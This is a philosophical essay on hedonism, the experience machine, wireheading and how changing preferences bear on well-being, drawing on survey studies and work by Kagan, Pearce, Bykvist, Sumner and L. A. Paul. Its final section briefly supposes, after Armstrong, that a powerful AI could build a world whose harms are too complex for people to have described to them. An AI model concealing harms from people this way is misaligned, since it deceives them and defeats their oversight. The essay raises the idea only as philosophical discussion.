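Hedonists have to explain why so many people want things that, in their view, do people no good in themselves. The usual explanation is that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who are absorbed in their work and their friends. If so, we would do well to want real friends and achievements for their own sake, even if pleasure were the only thing that made them worth having. The philosopher Roger Crisp has suggested that our respect for accomplishment may go back to ancestors who had practical reasons to encourage it.

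This story is plausible, but it supports hedonism less than it seems to. Evolution also gave us our attachment to pleasure, and for equally practical reasons. If a useful origin discredits the belief that achievement is good, it should also discredit the belief that pleasure is good. Hedonists usually reply that pleasure is different because we can tell it is good simply by feeling it. Much of the dispute depends on whether that reply is right.

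### What people say they would choose

Surveys can help show whether people would refuse the machine, and why. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, doubted that people refuse it because they value reality. They might instead be showing status quo bias, an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are. He tested this by reversing the offer. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life has been a computer program. You can return to reality, or stay and forget the conversation.

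De Brigard told one group of students that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison. He told another group that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and told a third nothing about their real lives.

Weijers objected that the reversed story has a bias of its own, because you are now used to life in the machine. He invented a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked students to ignore the effects on anyone else and say what would be best for Boris. He gave other students Nozick's original offer.

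*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), presented at a workshop, describes more recent surveys of Americans recruited online. Weijers offered them a permanent place in a machine where life would be vastly more enjoyable and free of illness, but they would meet no real people. In one version, he added that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact with them again.

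In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Richard Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life.

| Survey | The choice | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Leave your real life for Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
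| Weijers | Boris, with a more enjoyable life in the machine | 77 students | 54.5% |
| Weijers | Enter a machine for one | 140 Americans | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, after family and friends have entered theirs | 101 Americans | 68% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal happiness either way | 81 people recruited online | 10% |

Nozick was right that most people would prefer reality in his own version of the story. Besides the 84 per cent in Weijers's test, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven in which 71 per cent of people given a shorter version preferred reality. But a different wording or a different group of people can reduce or reverse that majority.

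De Brigard's groups were very small. If 12 out of 24 students choose the machine, the true figure among similar students could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. The group that heard nothing about their real lives also split roughly in half. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about ethics and AI, has suggested a reason to stay in the machine other than bias. The students had to suppose that a program designed for pleasure had produced their present lives, including the tax forms and back pain, so they might reasonably have concluded that the real world was terrible.

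### How much status quo bias explains

Weijers argued earlier, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. His later figures support a more modest claim, that people's answers depend partly on the details of the story. The share of students who would enter Nozick's machine and the share who would send Boris into his differ by about 40 percentage points, and Weijers produced that difference by changing the story in stages.

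He first removed distractions, such as the worry that the machine might break down, and acceptance rose by about 16 points. Asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12 points. Making both lives equally familiar to the stranger, so that neither was the status quo, added another 12. On these figures, status quo bias accounts for less than a third of the gap. Choosing for a stranger might also have weakened that bias, but the last two changes together account for only about three-fifths of the gap. These shares may also depend on the order in which he made the changes.

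The 16-point difference also counts slightly against Silverstein's view. He thought that readers who feared a breakdown only needed to use their imaginations better, and that most of them would still refuse. Most of Weijers's students did still refuse after he revised the story to remove such worries. But evidently many people had been answering a question about whether the machine would work, when philosophers thought they were answering one about what makes a life good.

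Some of what looks like status quo bias may be loyalty to other people. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that in De Brigard's stories, people who left the machine lost everyone they knew. When De Brigard asked students to imagine that their real lives were nothing like the ones they had known, 59 per cent said they would stay. Smith wrote a similar story that put more emphasis on starting again, and 71 per cent said they would stay. Someone who won't give up her husband for a new life in an unknown world isn't irrational, though her choice is harder to defend if he is part of the program.

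Weijers's 2018 surveys fit this explanation. Acceptance of the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent once everyone the respondents loved had left. Many apparently valued real life for the people in it. But nearly a third still chose a reality without those people over a far more enjoyable machine. Status quo bias doesn't obviously explain this, since the life they were used to had already gone.

Weijers also found that people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept. He tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, and he called the exercise "fishing", so these results are best treated as hypotheses for another study to test.

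*The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it, and that training in philosophy does not seem to protect people from biases of this kind. These findings are evidence against a reply philosophers sometimes make, that the public's biases don't matter because experts have learned to set them aside.

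De Brigard (2025) maintains his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, citing risk aversion as well as status quo bias and pointing to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But even if bias fully explained our refusal, that would only remove one argument against hedonism without providing one for it. Weijers concluded that his improved story neither refutes nor supports the idea that only experiences count.

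Rowland pointed out that even if most people favor the machine, most people need not be hedonists. A person may think that both reality and pleasure are good for Boris, and decide that much more pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. De Brigard's students seem to have weighed one good against another, since almost all of them preferred the machine to prison but only half preferred it to Monaco.

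### Two lives that feel the same

A fair test of whether people value reality as well as pleasure should offer equal pleasure in both options. Rowland did this, and 73 of his 81 respondents chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Rowland did not offer the option "it makes no difference", but only one of the 73 wrote anything suggesting they would have chosen it.

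The philosopher Eden Lin had proposed a more careful argument of this kind in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016). Two people, A and B, have lives that feel exactly the same from beginning to end. A's life takes place in reality and B's in an experience machine. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out the argument like this:

1. A is better off than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A is not better off than B.
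3. So hedonism is false.

Nobody in Lin's story has to decide anything, so fear of the machine and attachment to the present are less likely to affect our judgment. His first premise is about how well off A and B are, so he doesn't have to infer what is good for people from what they want. The argument then depends on whether A really is better off.

The title of Weijers and Nicholls's talk refers to a difficulty with cases like this, which is that choosing reality requires no sacrifice of pleasure. Let *p* be how likely you think it is that living in reality is good for a person in itself, and let *r* be how good it would be, measured in units of pleasure. When the two lives are equally pleasant, the expected gain from choosing reality is *p* × *r*. This is more than zero unless you are certain that reality has no value of its own. A hedonist with a one per cent doubt should therefore choose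 reality, as Nozick would.

Rowland's result is open to this objection because he asked what Boris should *choose*. It shows that most people think there is some chance that reality is good for Boris, but not how much they think it is worth. Lin asks us to judge who is better off, not which life to bet on. Still, a reader who would bet on A's life may find it hard to rule out that she also judges it better for the same reason.

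A better test would make the machine life more pleasant by some amount *d*. Someone who values reality should choose it as long as *p* × *r* is greater than *d*, so the value of *d* at which she switches to the machine shows how much pleasure she would give up for reality. When the lives were equally happy, one respondent in ten chose the machine, and when the machine was far more enjoyable, just over half did. Presumably many people would switch somewhere in between. But the two surveys used different people and slightly different stories, and neither measured the value of *d* at which people switch.

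### The deceived businessman

The person in the tank is inactive, alone and mistaken about nearly everything, so it is hard to tell which of these makes us recoil. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, described a case without most of these features. A businessman dies contented, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife has been unfaithful, his children were nice to him for what they could get, his neighbours pretended to respect him because he gave to charity, and his business partner has been stealing from the company, which is about to collapse.

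The businessman really did go to work, make decisions and spend his evenings with real people. He differs from a successful man with the same experiences only in what others hid from him. Nozick used a similar case in 1989 and asked whether we would want such a life for our children. Few parents would, however pleasant it felt. The businessman wanted his wife to love him, not just the pleasure of thinking that she did.

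The businessman held false beliefs and also lacked love and respect, and it is still unclear which of these was bad for him. We can separate them by considering a cheerful recluse who knows that nobody loves him and doesn't mind. If the recluse is also missing something good, then lacking love is bad even without deception. If not, the businessman's misfortune was having false beliefs.

This distinction determines whether the case counts against wireheading. The ten billion people might know all about their implants, which would make them like the recluse. If an objective-list theory is right, they are still worse off because they lack love and achievement. If only deception is bad, proposing the implants honestly would remove the objection.

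Kagan drew a more cautious conclusion from his example than most people who borrow it. He wondered how facts that never touched the businessman's body or mind could make *him* worse off, and suggested that perhaps the man did well even though his life went badly. Silverstein counts Kagan among the few recent defenders of hedonism because of the essay that makes this argument. An inspector who agreed with Kagan could say that the ten billion are doing very well but have poor lives. She would then have to decide whether she was trying to make people do well or to give them good lives.

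Some hedonists try to account for the case of the businessman without giving up on pleasure. The American philosopher Fred Feldman thinks of pleasure as an attitude of being pleased *about* something, such as one's daughter's affection. He considered a version of hedonism in which pleasure is worth more when the thing one is pleased about is true. The businessman's life then scores badly because he was pleased about things that weren't true.

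This counts against the tank but not against wireheading, because a wirehead who is pleased about how the current feels is pleased about a feeling that really exists. Feldman also considered giving a pleasure more value when its object deserves it. That could lower the value of the wirehead's pleasure, but somebody would have to decide which objects deserve to be enjoyed, and the resulting list would look very much like the lists of goods that hedonists set out to avoid.

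Desire theory might handle the businessman's case better than hedonism does, because he didn't get what he wanted. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) questions the common assumption that the machine is a problem only for hedonists. Wireheading also poses a problem for desire theory. If a wirehead wants nothing except the current, all her desires are satisfied, and a simple desire theory implies that her life is going as well as it can. A desire theorist who objects has to appeal to desires other than the ones the wirehead has now.

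### Happiness by design

The most careful advocates of engineered happiness don't want the future of the ten billion either. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, an essay first published in 1999 and since revised, the British philosopher David Pearce (2026) proposes abolishing suffering by changing the genes that influence a person's usual mood, which he calls the hedonic set-point. People could still think, love and want things. He thinks critics confuse this with the rat at the lever, which he believes is driven by wanting and feels little bliss.

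Pearce has long argued for gradients of well-being rather than uniform bliss. Suppose a woman's mood now varies between minus 5 and plus 5, depending on what happens to her. Pearce would raise the whole range, perhaps to between plus 5 and plus 15. A quarrel with a friend would still feel worse than a reconciliation, so she would still have a reason to make up. Wireheading would hold her at plus 15 whatever happened, so she could no longer learn anything about her life from her feelings.

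He supports this by pointing to people who are already unusually cheerful and have no trouble keeping jobs and friends. They are good evidence that cheerfulness and competence can go together, but weaker evidence about people who could never feel bad, since even very cheerful people presumably grieve.

Nozick's objection would also concern grief. A woman whose worst day is plus 5 would feel fairly good at her husband's funeral, though less good than usual. Nozick thought we want our feelings to fit what has happened, and want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". Pearce could answer that natural selection shaped our present range of feeling through its effects on reproduction, whether or not it made our grief fitting. He could also ask how much pain Nozick would be willing to impose on people to make their feelings fit. That is a fair question, and it is urgent because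 so many people have severe depression.

A strict hedonist should find Pearce's gradients puzzling for the opposite reason. If people can live at plus 15, a hedonist should see no point in letting them drop to plus 5. Pearce can reply that people need ups and downs to look after themselves and each other, but that reason would disappear if machines did all the looking after. Anyone who would still prefer gradients then must think that responding to the world is worth something apart from the pleasure it brings.

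In *Wireheading Done Right*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson (2016) uses "wirehead" more broadly, for anyone who has changed their brain's reward system to be happy all the time. He distinguishes three ways to do it badly. Some people ignore the brain's tendency to counteract euphoria, as drug users do when they build up tolerance and then suffer withdrawal. Others find one lasting kind of euphoria and get stuck in it, losing interest in everything else. A third group become what he calls pure replicators, who survive and multiply without caring how anyone's experience feels, including their own.

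His remedy is to make each pleasure lead to a different one. He describes an imaginary couple, Leona and Link, who are energetic in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. Each state makes the next easier to reach and itself harder to prolong, so they never want to stay in one for long. He also lists traits that a successful wirehead should keep, including an accurate enough picture of the physical and social world and the ability to get out of a mental loop and to make other people happier.

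Leona and Link do things, learn things and have friends, so most of Nozick's reasons for refusing the tank don't apply to them. Nobody has built a brain like theirs, and the design may not work. Gómez-Emilsson's case for it is also largely about survival, since he argues that wireheads who can't earn a living will lose out to pure replicators. He does not argue that knowledge and friendship would be good for people who could manage without them.

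There is some evidence that people find this sort of change easier to accept. Hindriks and Douven asked people about the machine, a pill that would give them pleasant experiences, and a pill that would improve how they functioned. Far more people said they would take the pill that improved functioning. Perhaps people don't object to engineered minds and only want to stay in contact with the world.

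### Contact with reality

Carlsmith thinks that contact with reality can be worth wanting for its own sake. He objects that philosophers describe the machine too loosely. If real people share the simulation with you, and you understand it and know that it is a simulation, you may still have a good deal of contact with reality. To find out what matters, he imagines a worse machine, in which a physicist believes that she is discovering the laws of nature. The machine feeds her data that are false even about the simulated world and makes her overlook mistakes in her reasoning, so she is thrilled with a theory that is nonsense.

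In Carlsmith's preferred version, you learn that you have lived in such a machine all your life. You are alone in it, and your friends are crude puppets that the machine makes you find convincing. The real world is somewhat less pleasant than your present life, and you can do little to improve it, but it contains real people and real discoveries. If you are purely self-interested and accept hedonism, you should stay, because your life in the machine is more pleasant. Carlsmith usually finds that he wants to leave, though he hesitates when he imagines that the real world would leave him permanently listless or mildly depressed.

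Carlsmith's case avoids two of the problems with the surveys. Status quo bias favours staying in the machine, so it can't explain a wish to leave, and choosing reality now means giving something up. But the case is designed to make us want to leave. He admits that his description is not neutral, and a hedonist could write an equally moving one about the pleasures left behind.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point in his essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), using an example closer to wireheading. He had met the futurist Gregory Stock, who expected that pills would one day supply the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that the pills would be much more fun than doing science, and Yudkowsky answered that he would therefore make sure never to take one. Since he agreed about how the pills would feel, he can't have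 refused them because he misjudged his future pleasure. He wanted someone to make the discovery, and he valued happiness as one good thing among several.

A hedonist can still say that Yudkowsky is giving up something good for the sake of something that does him no good. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith needs to deny this. Carlsmith doubts that the concept of well-being is much use here. Someone can turn down a more entertaining but false history of ancient Rome simply because she wants to know what happened, without first proving that knowledge is good for her.

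That argument persuasively defends a person who refuses the wire for herself. But the inspector is choosing for ten billion others, and her own love of physics or Roman history doesn't entitle her to choose those pursuits for them. Carlsmith has a friend who would happily plug himself into an experience machine once the world's problems were solved. Carlsmith would miss him but would be glad for him to have the chance, if he still wanted it after careful thought. If the ten billion were all like this friend before anyone switched on the current, the inspector would have little reason to stop them. She would therefore need the proposal to include information about what they wanted before that point.

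## Deciding whose preferences count when wireheading changes them

Suppose the inspector does learn from the proposal what the ten billion people wanted before anyone switched on the current, and many of them did not want it. One of these, a translator called Ruth, turned down an implant at forty because she wanted to see her daughter grow up and to finish a book, but the authorities gave her one anyway. At fifty she wants only the current and would fight anyone who tried to turn it off. Ruth's preferences at forty and at fifty give opposite answers to an inspector who hopes to give her the life she prefers.

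Desire theory ought to help, since it ties a person's good to what she wants. It also implies that it is bad for us to want something that doesn't happen, as *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) explains. Most desire theorists add that a stronger desire matters more. They agree less about whether a longer-lasting desire does too. Ruth's desire for the current is stronger than almost any she had before, and she may have it for a century.

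### Earlier desires or later ones

One rule is to count the desires a person has when the decision is made. Ruth at forty refuses, so by this rule the wire is bad for her. This protects her from the authorities, but it gives old desires more weight than they usually deserve. A seven-year-old boy who longs to drive trains is no worse off if he becomes a contented nurse. The rule also doesn't help with people born after the implants arrived, who never had a life without one that they could prefer.

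If later desires count instead, the wire is good for Ruth, because at fifty she has what she wants. But then anything that makes people want what they are about to get is good for them. The philosopher Christoph Fehige imagines painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. It is hard to believe this would benefit Kate. The philosopher Connie Rosati similarly argues that when people's desires come from hypnosis or a mad neurosurgeon, what they now care about doesn't suit them, because someone has altered them to fit it.

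Later desires still matter to some extent. Once Ruth has the implant, cutting the current would frustrate her strongest desire, which is plausibly bad for her even though giving her the implant was wrong. So an inspector could refuse to create the world of the ten billion and also refuse to unplug it if it already existed.

### Adding up every desire

It seems fairer to count all the desires Ruth ever has. Suppose that she will live to 140 with or without the implant, that an ordinary year gives her 4 more units of fulfilled desire than of frustrated desire, and that a year on the wire gives her 10. An ordinary life then comes to 140 × 4 = 560. Forty ordinary years followed by a hundred on the wire come to 160 + 1,000 = 1,160. Her refusal at forty would outweigh this gain only if frustrating it counted for more than 600 units, which is more than she would gain from an entire ordinary life.

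The philosopher Derek Parfit showed what is wrong with this kind of sum in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire is not unpleasant unless it goes unfulfilled for an hour, and you will always have plenty of the drug. The injections give you no pleasure, and the rest of your life goes on as before. By the simple sum, your life is now much better, because you fulfil a strong desire every day. Few people would accept the first injection. A hedonist would also refuse the drug but might still recommend the wire, because the current feels good and the drug doesn't.

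The American philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would replace his attachments with new ones. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* supposes that he loves his partner Sam, his family, philosophy and mountain biking, and would have a very happy life with them without the pill. The pill would only raise his lifetime total. Many people would think he had good reason to refuse it. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) points out a problem for desire theory even when the totals are equal: the theory seems to imply that satisfying a desire you already have is no better for you than replacing it with an equally strong one and satisfying that. On that view, Ruth could swap her daughter for a stamp collection without loss if she came to care enough about the stamps.

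The political theorist Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that desire theorists should favour satisfying the desires people already have and be neutral about creating new desires and satisfying them. That would remove the case for both the pill and the wire. But a friend seems to benefit when she discovers a kind of music she comes to love, even though her desire for it is new. And if only existing desires count, a carefree teenager who has never thought about middle age would lose very little by dying before reaching it.

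Fehige proposed that a frustrated desire is bad for a person, while a satisfied one leaves her no better off than if she had never had it. On this view, Ruth gains nothing when the current creates a desire and then satisfies it. The view may still favour the implant, because ordinary people have frustrated desires every day and people on the wire have almost none. The implant may therefore prevent more frustration than it causes by overriding one refusal. Fehige's view also implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having existed, which he accepts and most people won't.

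Parfit thought it more plausible to count only *global* desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Someone addicted to the drug in his example can look at her life as a whole and prefer one without the injections, however many small desires they satisfy. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that theories that equate well-being with life satisfaction always have the same implications as this version of desire theory. Neither theory settles Ruth's case, because at fifty she considers her whole life and prefers the wire, and she would presumably rate that life ten out of ten in a survey.

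### A standard that changes with the life

The Swedish philosopher Krister Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, uses a grid to study such cases. Each row describes a person's attitudes while she leads one life, and each column is a life she might judge. Positive numbers mean that she favours a life and negative numbers that she is against it. Ruth's grid might look like this:

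| | Ordinary life | Life on the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes while living the ordinary life | 6 | −8 |
| Attitudes while living on the wire | 0 | 10 |

Whichever life Ruth leads, she prefers it to the other. In Bykvist's own example, a philosopher chooses between a post at Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever he picks. Bykvist holds that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. Ruth's −8 therefore doesn't count, which leaves 6 for the ordinary life and 10 for the wire.

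He has a good argument for ignoring the −8. Change the numbers so that Ruth's ordinary life leaves her numb, and so that the current makes her pleased with everything, including the thought of her old life:

| | Ordinary life | Life on the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes while living the ordinary life | 0 | −2 |
| Attitudes while living on the wire | 8 | 6 |

Ruth prefers the ordinary life whichever life she leads, so it seems better for her. But she favours life on the wire while living it, and doesn't favour the ordinary life while living that. If a life is good for someone exactly when she favours it while living it, the wire is good for Ruth and the ordinary life isn't, so the ordinary life can't be better, which contradicts the first conclusion. Bykvist avoids the contradiction by rejecting the idea that a person's preference between two lives determines which is better for her.

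Bykvist can deny that Ruth's 10 is the kind of attitude that counts. He counts only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and he assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout life, whereas Ruth's changed at forty. Without these restrictions, his view would seem to favor wireheading, because a current that made everything look good to someone would make any life good.

Some desire theorists would first ask what kind of desire the 10 measures. They distinguish being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and count only the attraction. They would therefore exclude craving without enjoyment, which electrodes can produce in rats. But if Ruth enjoys the current as well as craving it, her attraction is genuine and the problem remains.

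### What a better-informed Ruth would want

Perhaps Ruth's good depends on what she would want if she knew more. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no errors in reasoning. In *Moral Realism* he gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids.

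An adviser like this is useful if the current produces a craving with no pleasure in it, because the informed Ruth knows this and tells the actual Ruth to refuse. If the pleasure is real, we have to ask which Ruth to inform. With all the relevant facts, Ruth at forty may still want to finish her book and Ruth at fifty may still want the current. Bykvist doubts that information will make such people agree, because what a person wants once she has the facts depends on her character.

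Bykvist allows that people will sometimes give up a desire when they learn they are going to lose it. A bachelor who wants to marry only if he would still want to be married afterwards will lose interest when he learns that he wouldn't. Other desires don't depend on whether the person will keep them. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy. Ruth may want to look after her daughter even if she stops caring about her. If so, hearing that the wire will remove this wish won't change her mind.

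Another difficulty is close to one that the philosopher David Sobel raised about fully informed advisers in general. The adviser has to know what the current feels like. Reading about it would leave out the fact that matters most to a hedonist, but trying it might change her as it changed Ruth, and then she would no longer be an independent judge. The best version of the adviser would feel the current and then recover completely, with a clear memory of the bliss and no craving. But nobody knows what she would say, and two people who recovered this way might still disagree.

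### Preferences that adjust to circumstances

Even if no adviser can settle the matter, we may still be suspicious of how Ruth came to want the current. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive. Wanting what he can't have is uncomfortable, so the fox stops wanting the grapes without choosing to or noticing the change. Elster contrasted this with learning. Someone who has learned from experience that she prefers the country to the city should still prefer it after she moves back to the city. If her preference flips every time she moves, she was only getting used to wherever she was.

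The economist Amartya Sen worried about how this affects measures of welfare. People in long-term poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine, in which about half the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows were probably not that much healthier. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who has worked with Sen, described Indian women who had come to accept violence at home or lower pay as part of a woman's life. Both recommend asking what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can get an education or leave a violent husband, as well as whether they are satisfied.

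Ruth's preference isn't adaptive in quite the fox's way, because her old life was still within reach when the current removed her wish for it. But Elster's comparison with moving house suggests a test. The inspector could turn the current off until the craving fades, then ask Ruth what she wants. If she asks for her book, her enthusiasm for the wire lasted only while the current was on. A hedonist will object that by then she has forgotten how good the current was, so the inspector should also check how well she remembers it.

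Nussbaum thinks a government should give people real opportunities and let them decide whether to take them, and she distinguishes a person who fasts from one who is starving. Someone who could leave the wire for friends and work, but stays on it while thinking clearly, resembles the person who fasts. If Ruth at fifty can no longer want to leave, she is more like the person who is starving.

The idea of adaptive preference is easy to abuse, because it lets observers dismiss anyone whose contentment surprises them. As the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has pointed out, non-disabled people have used it to discount disabled people who say their lives are good. A preference isn't mistaken just because someone formed it by adjusting to circumstances, since people adjust to nearly everything. The label gives the inspector a reason to look for other evidence.

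The philosopher L. W. Sumner built this caution into his theory of well-being. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) he argued that a person is doing well when she is happy with her life and her happiness is informed and autonomous. This means that her happiness must not depend on ignorance of facts that would change how she feels about her life, and that she must judge her life by her own standards, not ones produced by indoctrination or conditioning.

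Ruth can easily meet the requirement to be informed, because the inspector can tell her everything about the implant and she will be as happy as before. But she would be as happy whatever she heard, so passing the test means little. Her happiness fails the requirement of autonomy, since the current supplied the standard by which she now judges her life. Under Sumner's theory, then, the inspector shouldn't treat Ruth's judgment of how well she is doing as final, but the theory doesn't establish how well Ruth is actually doing. The verdict might also differ for a neighbour who had the implant fitted after years of thought because she wanted to stop wanting other things. Elster called deliberately reshaping one's own desires "character planning", and he didn't think it threatened autonomy in the way that sour grapes do.

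### Choosing to become someone else

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks you to imagine having the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it. They say that it is wonderful, that they would never go back, and that you can't understand until you have tried it. Paul argues that you can't make this choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one you like better, because you can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one, and by then you will have a vampire's preferences. She thinks having a first child is a real choice of this kind.

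The wire fits the description closely. Ruth's neighbour can't accurately imagine the bliss, and it will replace the standard she is using to decide. Ten billion people can tell her they are glad they got the implant, but their reports would help her only if they could have turned out otherwise. When most parents say they don't regret having children, that is informative because some parents do. If the current would make anyone glad of it, whatever else her life was like, unanimous gladness shows only that the implants work.

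Paul suggests making such choices for the sake of discovery. You might become a parent to find out what it is like and who you will become, without claiming to know that you will enjoy it. This reason is attractive for parenthood, which keeps giving you things to discover, but weaker for the wire. Ruth's neighbour would learn how the current feels in the first minute, and there may be nothing more to discover after that.

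We can still criticise some transformative choices. A drug that left people unable to recognise their children would transform them, and we don't need to take it to have good reasons to refuse. Even so, Paul's argument makes it hard for the neighbour to defend either choice by consulting her own preferences, because the answer depends on whether she uses the preferences she has before the change or after it.

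### Fast change and slow change

People's values change all the time without implants, and most of us think some of those changes were improvements. A commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* described a future in which people give up their bodies, then replace each part of their minds with something that works better, and gradually stop distinguishing themselves from one another, until nothing human is left. They take each step voluntarily because they see what comes next as better than what they have. The commenter saw no reason to call the outcome bad. Another reader asked whether all that mattered was that each step was voluntary, even if the people at the start would have hated the end.

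Someone answered that we call it wireheading when preferences change fast and "the march of progress" when they change slowly. A reader of Railton's *Moral Realism* replied that they had come to doubt that we really value what we consciously believe we value. If there are facts about what is good for us, as there are about what Lonnie should drink in Railton's example, then some changes bring people's preferences closer to what is good for them, and others only alter what they want.

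The joke is right that speed doesn't determine whether a change is good. Suppose the authorities had given Ruth a dial with fifty notches and turned it up by one notch a year. By ninety, she would be in the same condition that the operation produced in an afternoon. If that condition is bad after the operation, reaching it over fifty years doesn't make it good. Slow change may still be safer, because it leaves time for consent, argument and second thoughts.

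Asking for Ruth's consent at each step protects her less than it seems to, because each increase changes the preferences she uses to judge the next one. Let *u*ₖ(*n*) be how highly Ruth values life at notch *n* when her dial is at notch *k*. She will agree to every increase as long as *u*ₖ(*k* + 1) is greater than *u*ₖ(*k*) each time. But *u*₀(50) can still be far below *u*₀(0), which means that the Ruth who agreed to the first notch would have been horrified by the last.

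As a general rule, it would be too strict for the authorities to require that Ruth approve the final state before she starts. Few Europeans in 1600 would have approved of a society that let people mock its religion, yet many of us think we were right to end up with one. It would be more reasonable to require that Ruth know, at each notch, where the dial is likely to lead and what her earlier selves thought of it.

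The same thread discusses whether consent is free if someone else arranged it. One participant asked whether B is free if A always knows what B will choose and can set up the facts accordingly. Another replied that if I offer you a box with $5 or a box with $500,000, I know which you will take, and you still seem free. But you don't seem free, they added, if I secretly adjust your surroundings until you decide to be a plumber instead of a blogger. The difference seems to depend partly on whether the arrangement is open. Ruth's consent counts for more if she knows who controls the dial and what they hope to get from it.

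The reasons for a change in preferences are a better guide than consent to whether the new preferences should count. Many Western societies have largely stopped honouring their ancestors. If they stopped because they no longer believed the dead could be pleased or offended, they had a reason, and new evidence about the dead might change their minds. But if the rites were simply expensive and the dead didn't object, their values merely drifted. The current affects Ruth the same way whether her book is good or bad and whether her daughter is thriving or in trouble. If she had instead given up the book because she reread it and found it dull, she could have told us what changed her mind.

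A hedonist can say that Ruth has a reason too, since she has learned how good the current feels. Lonnie learns similarly when he drinks something clear and feels better. Her discovery would justify wanting the current more than she did, but it doesn't explain why she stopped caring about her daughter, because finding a great pleasure is not evidence that a child no longer matters.

Changes also differ in whether people can go back, and an off switch doesn't guarantee that they can if the current removes the wish to use it. A better arrangement would turn the current off for a month each year, long enough for the craving to fade, and turn it on again only for those who asked. If Ruth asked for it every year with a clear memory of both lives, that would give the inspector much better evidence than a century of untouched switches would. Being able to go back lets people correct a mistake, but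 it doesn't determine whether the change was one. Learning to read and having a child can both be good, though neither can be undone.

### Terrible in a way that nobody could explain

All these tests assume that someone can say what is wrong with a life, at least after enough thought. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019), Armstrong asked whether that is always possible. By a hellworld he means a world of very low value by our standards, though it might look positive or even irresistible from the outside. He thinks a powerful AI could make the terrible parts too complex for anyone to describe to us. A person can take in only so much information, and even less without her values changing. When a reader questioned how much less, Armstrong asked whether the reader could imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without his values changing.

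Kaj Sotala, another participant, thought that such a lecture would mostly change people's views about how to get what they want, not their basic values. Armstrong answered that on many subjects we have no basic values until someone asks us about them, and that the wording of the question then influences the values we form. He cited a survey in which Americans were much more willing to admit Soviet journalists if the interviewer had first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones.

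But it might still be possible to summarize a world that nobody can describe in full. Armstrong imagines a trustworthy AI that always tries to improve our understanding. It could at least tell us which of our values the world violates and how it worked out that we have them. If even this were impossible, he finds it hard to see how the world could violate *our* values, since those values come from us.

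A commenter called avturchin tried to produce a counterexample, proposing a pain far worse than any on Earth that occurs only in animals or in people who can't speak, or that erases the memory of itself. A world with such pain would look just like ours. Armstrong pointed out that avturchin had just described such a world. The pain is undetectable, which is a different problem, because we can understand what would be wrong with that world but can't find out whether we are in it. Avturchin then compared indescribable badness to the truths that Gödel showed a formal system can't prove, and Armstrong admitted that this was what he feared.

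Sotala also divided hellworlds into two kinds. One kind violates its inhabitants' values and makes them suffer. In the other, nobody suffers, but we would find the world hellish. Many readers react this way to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people are happy in a shallow way and have little individuality. Sotala doubted that the second kind is really a hellworld, because shallow happiness seems to have a small positive value. If we had grown up there, we wouldn't think that living there was worse than death. He added that a great many people might suffer during the transition if someone forced them into such a world.

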